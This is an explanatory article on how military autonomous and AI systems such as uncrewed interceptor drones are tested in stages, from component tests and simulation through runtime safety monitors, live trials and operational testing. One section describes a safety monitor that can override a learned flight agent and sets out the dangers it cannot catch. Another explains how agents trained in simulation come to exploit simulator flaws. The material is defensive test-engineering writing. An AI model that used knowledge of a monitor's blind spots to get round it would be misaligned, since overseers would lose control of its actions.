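# How military AI systems are tested in stages, from components to trials against human opponents

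## Why are military AI systems tested in stages?

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a new system can do, where it fails, and whether it is good enough for its intended use. Long before aircraft, missiles and radars contained artificial intelligence (AI), armed forces usually tested them in stages, from single parts on a workbench to ordinary troops using the finished system in conditions close to combat. They now apply much the same stages to autonomous combat systems, such as uncrewed fighters and drones that hunt other drones. Most of the public rules for this testing are American, so the standard vocabulary is too, and other armed forces may divide the stages differently.

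### The basic terms

Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. In evaluation, people judge those data against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from the decision to field a system, which an authority outside the test organisation usually makes. That authority also weighs military need, cost and schedule, so a mediocre system can enter service because troops need something now, and a government can cancel one that tested well.

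Testers always measure a specific system under test, meaning the exact hardware and software version in the trial. The same drone with a later software version is, strictly speaking, a different system.

Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the real world. An interceptor that reaches the 200 kilometres per hour in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if the drones it has to catch fly at 250. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for operational testing, formally defines both words only for models and simulations, but engineers commonly use them for whole systems. Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a largely unrelated sense. Their "validation data" are the examples on which they check and tune a model during training.

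Specialists run developmental testing under controlled conditions while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and compare the system with its specification. The Department of Defense defines operational testing as realistic testing of a system that represents the production or fielded version, under combat conditions and with typical military users. The users matter as much as the conditions, because a test engineer who knows a system's quirks may get good results that a tired corporal cannot.

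### Which systems are meant

Autonomy and AI are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "autonomy" to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine, which can carry it out without external control. AI, the ability of machines to do things that normally take human intelligence, is a way to achieve autonomy. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, is one kind of AI. An autonomous vehicle could navigate entirely by rules that programmers wrote, and a program that sorts photographs may use machine learning without being autonomous.

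Testers judge an AI component mostly by measures of performance, such as how often it spots a drone in an image, and the autonomous system by measures of effectiveness, such as whether the airfield it guards is still usable after an attack. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautions that good performance by the component does not necessarily make the system effective. The US Department of Defense provides separate guidance for AI itself in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

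The systems covered here sense their surroundings, make decisions and act physically in combat. Testers often describe this as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model that came from the study of human decisions in war. A person may have to approve each action, may only watch and step in when something looks wrong, or may have no part in it, and one aircraft can switch between these arrangements during a single flight. American policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so some autonomous combat systems don't meet the definition.

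Decision-support software is different because it has an effect only when a person acts on its advice. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced "Agent Network", a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues point out that the operator's reliance on such software affects performance, so a test of the software alone leaves out part of what determines the result. Wrong advice may also be harder to recognise than a drone missing its target.

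### The usual sequence

The sequence usually begins with component tests and simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop tests follow, which run the real onboard computer, and perhaps the real sensors, in a simulated world. Supervised live trials come next, often on a surrogate platform, a cheaper or safer vehicle that carries the autonomy software in place of the intended vehicle. Human-opposed trials then have people who are free to adapt try to defeat the system. The last stages are operational testing and then monitoring in service. Ideally, each stage has exit criteria, which are results the system must achieve before moving on.

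A small interceptor drone built to protect an airfield by ramming attacking drones might go through several stages of testing. Its developers first run the image detector on thousands of recorded pictures of drones, gulls and clouds. Then they run the complete software every night in a simulation, where it flies an interceptor against simulated attackers. When engineers connect the actual flight computer, they may find that the detector, which ran quickly on an office computer, lags on the smaller chip. Next, a slow foam aircraft carries the software over an empty range and chases a cooperative target while a safety pilot stands ready to override it. Experienced drone pilots then try to beat it by diving out of the sun, flying in pairs or releasing a balloon. If the interceptor passes, an ordinary air-defence unit uses production models to guard a mock airfield for several days, in rain and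 radio jamming, with friendly helicopters flying nearby. Testers keep collecting data once the interceptor is in service, because attackers will change their tactics and the developers will change the software.

In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order. After a bad flight, the software goes back to the simulator, and a newer version may be in simulation while an older one is flying. The Department of Defense now wants its testers to replace the "waterfall" of separate, sequential test programmes with a continuum in which the stages overlap and testing continues after fielding, because the software changes too often for a serial process, in some cases weekly or even daily. It also acknowledges a tension between speed and quality, since independent testers have to report quickly enough to be useful without making their reports less credible. A continuum still has stages, because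 a simulated intercept and a live one provide different kinds of evidence even when the tests overlap.

### Why not test the finished system at once?

The most obvious reason is safety. In a crewed aircraft, a trained person can step in before a software fault causes an accident. The Department of Defense notes that removing this person shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and that tests of autonomous systems may often have to begin before anyone fully understands the risks. Simulators and empty ranges allow such a system to fail without hurting people. An uncrewed aircraft puts no pilot at risk, though, and CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to that fact so it can test more efficiently. The risk to people on the ground and in nearby aircraft remains the same.

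Testing in stages also saves money, because a simulated crash costs almost nothing and a real one costs an aircraft. The larger saving probably comes from finding faults early. A fault in the detector can be fixed by retraining in the first month, but may require new cameras across a whole fleet in the fourth year. Both CNAS and the Department of Defense argue that errors are cheaper to fix early. However, the cheap early stages are also the least realistic, so faults that appear only under realistic conditions tend to appear late, when redesign costs the most. The Department's solution is to introduce realistic operating conditions in the early tests, and CNAS would also have operators work alongside developers from the start.

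The third reason, which gets less attention but may matter most to engineers, is that staging helps them trace a failure to its cause. Suppose the interceptor, on its first live flight, passes 20 metres behind its target. The camera may be out of calibration, the detector may be slow, the guidance software may be written for a tighter turn than the airframe can make, or a gust of wind may have interfered. If the engineers have already measured a delay of 0.2 seconds between image and command, and the two aircraft were closing at 100 metres per second, the delay alone accounts for 20 metres. Without the earlier measurement, they could not tell from one miss which of the four causes was responsible.

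Good component results are not enough, because every part of the chain has to work. If four components each work 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all four work together about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Real components do not fail independently, because a late detection spoils the track and a spoiled track produces a bad turn. The Department of Defense lists two risks of this kind: a system can fail although every component is "fully functioning", and testers may overestimate a system because they fed its components only ideal inputs. It draws a comparison with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem before installation and keep testing throughout the flight programme.

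### What learned software changes

In rule-based software, a programmer writes down what the system should do. One line of the interceptor's code might start the final dive when the target is less than 300 metres away and getting closer. A tester can read that line, try it at 299 and 301 metres, and reasonably expect it to work the same way at 200 metres as at 250.

Learned software has no line of code that defines a drone. Developers show a detector many labelled pictures, and training adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The rule lies somewhere in those numbers. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, adds that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. The detector may also have learned the wrong rule. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle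 that appears to recognise stop signs but actually brakes for a certain shade of red. An interceptor whose training pictures all had blue skies could have a similar flaw, and nobody would find it by reading the code.

The difference between hand-written and learned software is one of degree, because hand-written software can also grow too large to analyse thoroughly, and most real systems combine the two. But a learned agent, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, makes several parts of staged testing harder.

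One difficulty is writing the specification. Verification means checking a system against its requirements, but the people who write them cannot list every situation in which a combat system will have to choose. In the guidebook's example, a robot arm has to pick up a tool. The requirement "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with another requirement that the arm grasp the tool. A list of forbidden objects is no better, because something missing from the list will eventually turn up in the workspace. For the interceptor, the requirement might be "keep clear of friendly aircraft", which leaves open how far away to stay and what to do if the attacker is flying just behind a friendly helicopter. Rule-based autonomous systems have this problem too, but their programmers have to write down an answer that others can read and dispute.

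Another reason is that testers cannot try every situation. Ten conditions (wind, light, cloud, target speed and so on) with ten settings each make ten billion combinations. At one live intercept a minute, day and night, testers would need about 19,000 years to try them all. A thousand simulators each running an intercept every second would need nearly four months for a single software version. The Department of Defense puts the real number of combinations in the range of billions to trillions. Testers have always had to sample. With a bomb or a wing, they can use physics to estimate what happens between the points they tried, but a learned component may have no underlying physical model that allows this, in which case its behaviour in an untested situation is unknown.

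Finally, an autonomous aircraft has no pilot to compensate for its errors. A pilot can ignore a false radar return, and can slow down or turn back in unexpected weather. Test programmes for crewed aircraft could therefore leave many unusual situations untested, because a trained person would probably cope. In an autonomous aircraft, the software has to handle those situations, so testers also have to check that it can. The guidebook calls the transfer of human safety knowledge into such a design "a massive, complicated endeavor".

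Some researchers doubt that evidence from testing the parts carries over to the whole system at all. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, including that behaviour is repeatable and that results for components hold once the components work together. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight. They focus on command software that chooses its own tools, keeps memories between sessions and delegates work to other agents. A flight-control agent that does not change after training has few of those properties, so the argument applies to it only in part, though it applies more strongly when several such aircraft fly together.

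The official test procedures do not yet cover every kind of military AI. The December 2024 version of the Department of Defense manual focuses on supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples like the interceptor's pictures. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a score, and developers have used it to train agents for air combat. The Pentagon's general rules for operational testing still cover an aircraft carrying such an agent.

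## What should each stage establish before the next begins?

Each test stage should support a claim that the next stage relies on. When engineers first put the interceptor's software into a real aircraft, they rely on simulator tests to show, roughly, that the software does nothing dangerous in the conditions planned for that flight. Exit criteria specify how much evidence for the claim is enough. Good criteria include the conditions as well as the score, because "finds 95 percent of drones" means little without the distance, the light and the size of the drone.

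The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes what various test methods can show. Its advice is not binding, and the Department does not claim that the methods guarantee success. The numbers in the examples below are illustrations, not official thresholds.

The Department recommends alternating between simulations, which can cover a huge number of situations only by simplifying them, and realistic exercises, which are accurate but cover very few. Testers first run a large batch of cheap simulations to find where the software clearly succeeds, where it clearly fails and where the outcome is in doubt. They then use the expensive, realistic tests on the doubtful cases, because another easy success or certain failure would teach them little. If the realistic results match the simulations, they add components or harder conditions and start again. A mismatch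 usually means that a model or assumption behind the simulations was wrong, so they fix it and run the batch again.

When testers deliberately pick difficult targets, the scores are harder to interpret. An interceptor that hits 12 of 20 such targets in the realistic tests may do much better in ordinary use.

### Requirements and components

Before any software exists, the requirements must make it possible to tell a good decision from a bad one. The Department of Defense wants them to define which decisions the system must make, what it needs to know to make them, how to judge the result and under what conditions the requirements apply. For the interceptor, one decision is whether to attack now or take a second look. To decide, the system needs an estimate of the target's type and distance and the positions of friendly aircraft. This stage is complete when testers, who should already be on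 the team, can write a test for every requirement.

Component tests should then establish that each part works within known limits. The Department recommends starting with an isolated AI component and the sensor that feeds it, such as a detector and its camera. An exit criterion might be that the detector finds a half-metre drone at 400 metres in at least 95 percent of daylight images, with no more than one false alarm an hour. The team should also have to record where the detector fails, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If 90 percent of the test images show clear sky and the rest show trees, a detector that scores 99 percent against sky and only 59 percent against trees still averages 95 percent.

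For some components, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. One method, model checking, builds a finite model of the design and uses a program to check every state the model can reach. Engineers might use it to prove that the interceptor's arming logic never arms the aircraft on the ground. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, whereas this kind of proof covers everything the model can do, though not necessarily everything the real system can do. The Department warns that the method takes a lot of resources for large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world. It would therefore be a poor way to judge how the detector copes with a low sun, though it would suit the arming logic.

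### Why component results do not add up

Suppose the interceptor has to detect a drone, identify it, track it, plan an approach and steer into it, and each function succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five will succeed in about 77 percent of attempts (0.95⁵).

The interceptor's success rate also depends on whether failures share a cause. It succeeds 75 percent of the time if the five functions never fail on the same attack, because their failures add up to 25 percent, and 95 percent of the time if they always fail together. As long as each function actually works 95 percent of the time, the true figure lies between those two, so 77 percent is close to the worst case. Fog that blinds the camera also spoils the identification and the track, so those failures occur in the same attacks and the overall success rate is higher than if they were spread across different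 ones.

The higher average is less reassuring than it looks, because an interceptor whose failures all come from fog never works in fog, and an enemy can wait for fog to attack. When one component backs up another, shared causes of failure lower the system's reliability instead of raising it. If two cameras each miss 5 percent of drones independently, both miss the same drone 0.25 percent of the time. If fog causes all the misses in both, that figure rises to 5 percent, 20 times as high.

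The 95 percent figures may not hold after integration either. Perhaps the developers tested the tracker with clean, hand-corrected detections, and its success rate drops to 80 percent when the real detector supplies late and jittery ones. The chain then succeeds about 65 percent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.80), even if failures are independent. That is below the 75 percent minimum, which assumed all five rates were 95 percent.

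A chain can also become more reliable if one function needs less from the function before it. If the detector finds a drone in 95 percent of single images but the tracker needs only one detection in three images, the detector will almost never cause a failure. With the other four functions still at 95 percent, the chain's success rate rises to about 81 percent. The gain is smaller if consecutive images look alike, because a detector that misses the drone in one will tend to miss it in the others.

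Multiplying component scores gives a rough estimate of how well the parts will work together, but only testing them connected gives the real figure. The Department of Defense recommends testing groups of components next, such as everything that contributes to the aircraft's picture of its surroundings, and only then the whole platform. It adds that integration tests are necessary but not sufficient, because some behaviour emerges only in complex, real-world conditions.

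### Simulation and the real computer

Simulation should establish that the complete software makes acceptable decisions across the intended range of conditions and that its failures are tolerable. The Department of Defense describes examining trillions of scenarios in faster-than-real-time simulations. That requires either enormous computing power or very simple scenarios.

Testers can save much of this effort by looking for conditions where the result changes quickly. If the interceptor catches 90 percent of targets flying at 45 metres per second but only 30 percent of those at 50, testers can concentrate on the speeds in between and skip hundreds of slower cases. Search programs can find such boundaries automatically and identify the conditions to try in live flight, but only if the simulation is reasonably accurate.

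In failure-path testing, testers feed the software invalid data, cut its network connection, fill its memory or make two processes compete for the same resource. They then check whether it reports the fault, recovers or at least degrades gradually. If the interceptor's camera freezes during the final dive, for example, the software should detect that the image is old, break off and climb, rather than keep steering towards the last image it received. Nobody can list every failure path in a complex system, so passing these tests shows only that the software can handle the faults testers thought to inject.

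Exit criteria for this stage might require that the system reach a safe state after every injected fault and that the team explain every loss of control in the last 100,000 runs. Both criteria depend on the simulation's accreditation, the official decision that it is good enough for this use.

Running the same software on the aircraft's own computer tests the narrower claim that decisions arrive in time. The criterion should apply to the slowest decisions as well as the average, because one late command can cause a miss. The Department also suggests connecting this set-up to operators' simulators to see whether people's confidence in the system matches its reliability. An operator who trusts the interceptor too much may not stop it from chasing a friendly helicopter, while one who trusts it too little will call off good intercepts.

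### How an unproven agent can fly

Testers of a learned agent face a circular problem. They can't fully show that it flies safely without flying it, and they shouldn't fly it before they know that it is safe. Runtime assurance gets around this by moving the safety claim to a different piece of software, a simple and predictable monitor with the authority to take over from the agent. In outline, it works like this:

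1. Engineers define the safe limits, such as a minimum height, the edge of the test range and the smallest permitted distance to other aircraft.
2. They design a recovery manoeuvre, for example levelling the wings and climbing.
3. In flight, the agent sends its commands to the monitor, which stands between the agent and the flight controls.
4. Many times a second, the monitor calculates from the aircraft's position and speed whether the recovery manoeuvre would still work a moment later if it let the command through.
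5. If the manoeuvre would still work, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the command and flies the manoeuvre itself.
6. The monitor records what happened, and the testers either return control to the agent or bring the aircraft home.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose the interceptor is diving vertically at 40 metres per second and must stay above 50 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the aircraft falls 20 metres in that time. If it then pulls out at constant speed with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity, it follows an arc with a radius of 40²/20 = 80 metres, so it loses another 80 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at 150 metres.

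Engineers can test this calculation thoroughly because it has few inputs and always works the same way, and they do not have to predict what the agent will do. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy when a validated monitor is on board, because the monitor steps in once the system leaves its defined tolerances. The monitor can protect any agent that fits its interface. Safety rests mainly on the monitor, so testers can measure the agent's performance in flight while the agent is still mediocre.

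The monitor protects only against dangers that the engineers foresaw and the sensors can measure. A minimum height will not stop the interceptor from ramming a friendly helicopter at 200 metres. The Department says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor also needs computing power and additional testing. The Department also allows for machine learning in the part that detects anomalies, which seems to reduce the monitor's advantage, since testers would have the same doubts about a learned monitor as about the agent.

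A monitor also affects the performance results. In the example, it stops the interceptor from diving vertically on a target flying at 100 metres, however good the agent is. Testers need to decide in advance how to count interventions. If the monitor intervened to save the aircraft on 15 of 40 flights, the aircraft has a perfect safety record even though the agent is far from ready to fly without the monitor.

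### Supervised live trials

Live trials should establish that the software behaves on a real aircraft as it did in simulation. They often begin on surrogate aircraft. The Department of Defense suggests working up from simulated physics to a cheap small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter surrogate such as the X-62A (a modified F-16), and finally to the intended aircraft. Using a surrogate that engineers already know well lets them examine the autonomy separately from the problems of a new airframe. However, the results apply only partly to the intended aircraft. A slow foam aircraft can show that the detector works with real clouds and a vibrating camera, but an intercept at 15 metres per second is weak evidence of how the system would perform at 100 metres per second.

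Live, virtual and constructive testing can add attackers and other aircraft that the range lacks. The real interceptor flies over empty ground while computers insert 20 simulated attackers into its data and a person in a simulator controls a friendly aircraft nearby. The Department values this because it exposes a live platform to difficult, fast-changing situations without the danger. But if the computers insert the attackers after the detector has processed the data, the trial does not test the detector.

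With so few flights, testers need to learn as much as possible from each. The Department recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording the software's internal state along with its actions. This might include the sensor data, the software's picture of its surroundings and the options it considered. Suppose the interceptor turns away from a drone at the last moment. If the record shows that the detector had classified the drone as a gull, the planner worked correctly and the detector needs more training images. If the classification was correct, the fault is in a later component. The record can also reveal a success that was due to luck, such as a hit on the right drone while the software was tracking another. These recordings cost money, produce a lot of data and may still not explain what happened inside a learned component.

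Testers can use performance growth curves to judge whether a system is improving fast enough. They plot major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time, fit a statistical model and estimate when the system will reach an acceptable level. In one common model from reliability engineering, total failures grow as a power of test time. If the total after *t* flight hours is 2√*t*, the interceptor has had 10 failures after 25 hours and 20 after 100. The current rate is then 1/√*t* failures an hour, which at 100 hours means one every 10 hours. If the exit criterion is one every 20 hours, the team can expect to need 400 hours in total, 300 more than it has flown.

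That forecast assumes the future will resemble the past. The Department cautions that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment, so a curve based on tests without jamming cannot predict the failure rate under jamming. The curve also assumes fairly steady progress, but retraining may remove several faults at once and introduce new ones.

A sensible criterion for leaving this stage is that the live results fall within a range the simulation team wrote down before the flights. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate if the team adjusts it afterwards until it matches. Even when the results meet this criterion, the aircraft has encountered only what the test team planned and controlled, and the target was not trying to win.

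### Human opponents and ordinary users

Human-opposed trials should establish whether the opponents can find an easy, repeatable way to beat the system. A list of the tricks that worked is more informative than an average score. The system might pass this stage if the opponents find no such trick in the time allotted, or if the developers counter each one and let the opponents try again. Passing cannot show that the system has no weakness, because the result depends on how skilled the opponents were and how long they had.

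Operational testing should establish that ordinary users can accomplish the mission with the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) assigns checks against the contract and key performance parameters to developmental testing, and passing them is not enough at this stage. For the interceptor, a criterion might be that an ordinary unit keeps the airfield open through five days of attacks without hitting a friendly aircraft.

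A realistic operational test includes other crewed and uncrewed systems, and threats that occur together. The Department of Defense asks testers to examine how threats interact, since a system may cope with radio jamming or a mass attack alone but not with both at once. Such tests are expensive and hard to organise, and they may still leave out threats that nobody can reproduce on a range.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) offers advice in four frameworks for testing AI-enabled systems, which cover the AI model, its use by people, its integration into a larger system, and operational testing. Like the stages, the frameworks separate a model's accuracy from its usefulness on a mission. The Department of Defense still referred to the framework on human use in its September 2025 guidebook, so at least that one was in use then, but it is unclear whether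 all four are current in late 2026. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets out the formal procedures for operational testing.

Operational tests are few and expensive, so testers would like to use earlier results too. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2024) covers research on Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate from earlier evidence and revise it as new results come in. These methods combine contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational results so that operational assessment can begin sooner.

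As a simplified example, suppose the interceptor succeeded in 90 of 100 developmental trials and then in 6 of 10 operational ones. Pooling all the trials equally gives a success rate of 87 percent (96 of 110). Counting each developmental trial as a tenth of an operational one gives 75 percent (15 of 20), and using the operational trials alone gives 60 percent. Someone has to decide how much the earlier trials resemble the mission, and that choice changes the result by up to 27 percentage points.

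### Combining the evidence

The Department of Defense holds that no single test method can produce enough evidence. It recommends that testers combine their results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a stated use. A small assurance case might support the claim that the interceptor will stay inside the test range. The monitor turns the interceptor around when it comes within 200 metres of the edge. The case rests on three narrower claims.

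| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The measured position is accurate to within 10 metres | Comparison with surveyed points on 30 flights |
| The aircraft needs no more than 150 metres to turn back | Turning tests at several speeds, in calm air |
| The monitor can override the agent | Deliberate faults on the real flight computer |

In the worst case, the aircraft is 10 metres closer to the edge than the monitor calculates and needs 150 metres to turn, so it uses 160 of its 200 metres and has 40 metres to spare.

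Engineers then look for "defeaters", facts that would break the argument. Wind is one, because the turning tests took place in calm air. If a turn takes eight seconds and the wind blows towards the edge at 15 metres per second, the aircraft drifts about 120 metres and leaves the range. The engineers can start the turn earlier or limit the claim to nearly calm days. Jamming of the satellite navigation is another defeater, and to address it they would need a second source of position data or another limit on the claim. A list of passed tests might not have revealed either gap.

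Assurance cases take a lot of work to build and maintain, and the Department concedes that it is hard to say how confident to be in the whole argument when parts of it rest on judgement. Assurance cases are probably most useful for showing an official which assumption to question.

Officials can approve a system before it is ready for every task. Under task-based certification, they approve it only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy, and add others as evidence accumulates. The Department compares this to the way people earn qualifications in training. The interceptor might first be approved to patrol and track, then to ram drones in daylight with no friendly aircraft nearby, and only much later to work in crowded airspace.

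The pass mark can come from existing standards for human operators. For example, an agent that flies an interceptor might have to do at least as well as a qualified person flying it by remote control. But an agent's certificate needs to cover narrower conditions than a person's for the same task, because a learned agent may not generalise in the familiar ways people do. An examiner who watches a human pilot land at three airfields can reasonably expect competence at a fourth. Approval for two tasks separately also doesn't guarantee that the system can do both at once.

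### Do fixed gates suit software?

One objection is that this approach comes from hardware. A wing that passes its load test in March is still the same wing in June, so testers can close that stage and move on. Software may change every week, and if every version had to pass every gate in order, testers would either delay updates or approve versions no longer in use. Gates can also distort development. The Department of Defense cites Goodhart's law in a discussion of metrics and policy: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Developers who know they must score 95 percent on a certain set of images have a reason to focus on those images.

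The Department treats testing as the continuum described earlier. Tests supply information whenever someone has a decision to make, and a single team carries what it learned from one test into the next. Automated tests run on each new version. Engineers isolate safety-critical code, such as the flight controls, so that changes to less important software need only limited testing, while changes to the critical code still get full testing.

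The Department acknowledges that contracts and current policy do not always support continuous testing, which becomes harder as systems grow. It also says it may be optimistic to assume that contractor, developmental and operational testing can be combined efficiently with operator training.

The objection is strong against gates tied to a date or a phase of the programme, but much weaker against gates tied to a step with new risks, such as the first flight, the first flight near people or the first use of a live weapon. A crash does the same damage however new the software is, so a new version should meet the same safety criteria before it takes such a step, even if automated tests can do most of the checking overnight. The Department allows evaluation criteria to evolve during an experiment, where the purpose is discovery, but if exit criteria could also change along the continuum, a programme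 could lower them whenever the system fell short.

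## When does a result from simulation count as evidence?

An exit criterion based on simulation, such as explaining every loss of control in 100,000 runs, is only as reliable as the simulator. A simulated result is evidence about a real system if someone has checked the simulator against reality, in similar conditions and for the same kind of question. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it.

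### Accreditation for one use

The Pentagon's general rules are in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024). Verification checks that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

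Suppose the specification for the interceptor's simulator makes air resistance grow with the square of speed. If a programmer codes the cube by mistake, verification should catch it. If the programmer codes the square correctly but the real aircraft meets much more resistance in a hard turn, the simulator passes verification but may fail validation.

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its intended use, so calling it "accredited" makes little sense unless that use is stated in some detail. The statement covers the kind of problem (a decision to field a weapon, say, or a choice between two designs), how people will run the simulation and what kind of output they will use. No simulator is accurate in every respect, and an error that doesn't matter for one question can change the answer to another. A simulator with crude clouds may predict the interceptor's battery life very well,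 but it cannot show whether the camera will pick out a grey drone against a real cloud.

Accreditation also applies to a particular version of the simulation and its data. The record must identify that version, the simulation's known limitations and who accredited it. The amount of checking can vary with the risk, so a rough design study needs less checking than a fielding decision.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) gives the detailed procedures for operational testing. The armed service's operational test agency accredits the simulation and must set the acceptance criteria at the start of the process, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For programmes on an oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports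 independently to the Secretary and to Congress, reviews the plans and analyses the results separately. The test agency must accredit the simulation before the runs that count as evidence, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

### How validation works

Testers first choose live reference points, which are real flights under recorded conditions. The manual recommends spreading them over as much of the operating range as possible. Testers then run the same conditions in the simulator and compare the results. Finally, they state the part of the operating range in which the results match, since a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others.

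The Department of Defense requires statistical methods for the comparison but leaves the choice fairly open. Comparing averages is the easiest method, but it can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose the team wants to use the simulator to show that the 100 metres of height the interceptor's safety monitor allows for a recovery is enough. The team triggers 40 recoveries in live flight, high above the ground, and 4,000 from the same dive in simulation. The figures below are imaginary.

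| Height lost in the recovery | Live flights | Simulated flights |
|---|---|---|
| 70 metres | 16 (40%) | 1,000 (25%) |
| 80 metres | 20 (50%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| 90 metres | 0 | 1,000 (25%) |
| 120 metres | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Average | 80 metres | 80 metres |

The simulated and live recoveries have the same average and median. But one in ten live recoveries needed 120 metres, which would have taken the aircraft 20 metres below its minimum height, and no simulated recovery needed that much.

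Comparing whole distributions is better but can still miss the problem. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the shares of live and simulated flights that lost no more than a given height, and finds the height at which those shares differ most. Here the largest difference is 15 percentage points, but with 40 live flights it would have to reach about 22 points for the test to flag a mismatch at the usual 5 percent level. Testers do better to examine the part of the distribution that matters for the intended use, which here is recoveries that lose more than 100 metres. If such recoveries happened once in 1,000 dives, the chance of seeing four or more in 40 flights would be about 1 in 11 million.

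Suppose all four long recoveries happened in gusty wind, which the simulator leaves out. Running it four million times would estimate the 80-metre average more precisely but never produce a 120-metre recovery. The manual distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. A huge number of runs can therefore seem like stronger evidence than it is.

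The engineers could now add gusts to the simulator and adjust them until its results match the 40 flights. They would then need new flights to validate it, because the manual forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. The manual describes a cycle in which the team predicts a result, tests it live and refines the simulation.

The old simulator might still be useful in steady wind. In the other 36 flights the average loss was about 76 metres, so the simulator's figure of 80 was slightly too high, which is the safer error here. The team could ask for accreditation limited to steady wind and to the dive it tested. It should probably fly a few more recoveries first, because it chose those limits after seeing the results.

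When testers use a simulation outside the conditions covered by live data, they are extrapolating, which the manual tells them to keep to a minimum. Its fallbacks include varying the inputs to see which ones matter, comparing the simulation with a more detailed one, and asking experts to review it. Testers can also validate the parts of a model separately, along with the connections between them. Physical laws sometimes justify applying a result from one condition to another. These methods are weaker than a live comparison because a more detailed model or an expert may share the simulation's mistaken assumptions. The manual says that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation.

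Joining several accredited models can also introduce errors, because their assumptions may conflict. If one model outputs height above sea level and another takes height above the ground as input, the combined simulation could fly the interceptor into a hill even though each model is valid on its own.

### Learned agents and simulator errors

With a learned agent, the simulator may have influenced the behaviour that testers are trying to measure. Developers who use reinforcement learning often train agents in simulation, where an agent can fly millions of practice intercepts and keep whatever behaviour raises its score. If an error in the simulator makes some manoeuvre unrealistically effective, the agent may come to depend on it, because training gives the agent no way to distinguish the simulator's quirks from regularities that hold in the real world.

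Suppose the interceptor's simulated motors respond instantly, while the real ones take a tenth of a second. In simulation, the agent learns to aim with rapid, small corrections just before impact. On the real aircraft, each correction arrives late, the next one overcompensates, and the interceptor swings from side to side past its target. Simulated opponents can also be unrealistic. If they always break to the left, an agent that learns to cut inside that turn will do very well against them but fail against a drone that breaks to the right.

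The Department of Defense calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap" and says that closing it is particularly important for reinforcement learning. When AI agents first flew the X-62A, the flights also differed from simulation.

This makes validation harder than it is for an ordinary aircraft. Suppose a simulator is accurate in 99 percent of the situations a human pilot would normally get into. An agent that scores better in the remaining 1 percent may spend most of its time there. So testers can't assume that a simulator validated with human pilots is good enough for a learned agent. They need reference points from live tests in the situations the agent tends to enter, and those situations may change whenever developers retrain it.

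Testing an agent in its training simulator will not reveal a problem caused by an error in that simulator, since the test contains the same error. A second simulator from a different team may reveal it if the two teams made different mistakes. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators to separate the evaluation from the developer's goals. It also warns that some decision software may work properly only in real time. Speed is one of the main advantages of simulation, but running such software faster than real time can make the results less realistic.

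One partial remedy is domain randomisation. For each practice flight, a program picks a new motor delay, perhaps between 0.02 and 0.2 seconds, and varies conditions such as lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise. An agent that has to succeed across the whole range can't rely on one exact value, so it is more likely to cope with the real one. Testers can use the same technique to generate scenarios that nobody would have thought to write by hand.

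Randomisation varies only what the simulator contains. If the simulator has no gusts, varying the motor delay will not teach the agent to handle them. Choosing the ranges also takes expert knowledge. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real value, and a very wide one may make the agent fly more cautiously than it needs to.

A score from randomised tests also does not predict how often the system will succeed in service. Suppose the interceptor hits 90 percent of its targets in clear air and 20 percent in fog. If the program puts fog in half the runs, the average is 55 percent. At an airfield with fog 5 percent of the time, the average would be 86.5 percent. The 55 percent figure is fine for comparing two versions of the software but wrong as a forecast for that airfield. The Department cautions that biases in the randomisation can skew test results.

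### Mixing real aircraft with simulated ones

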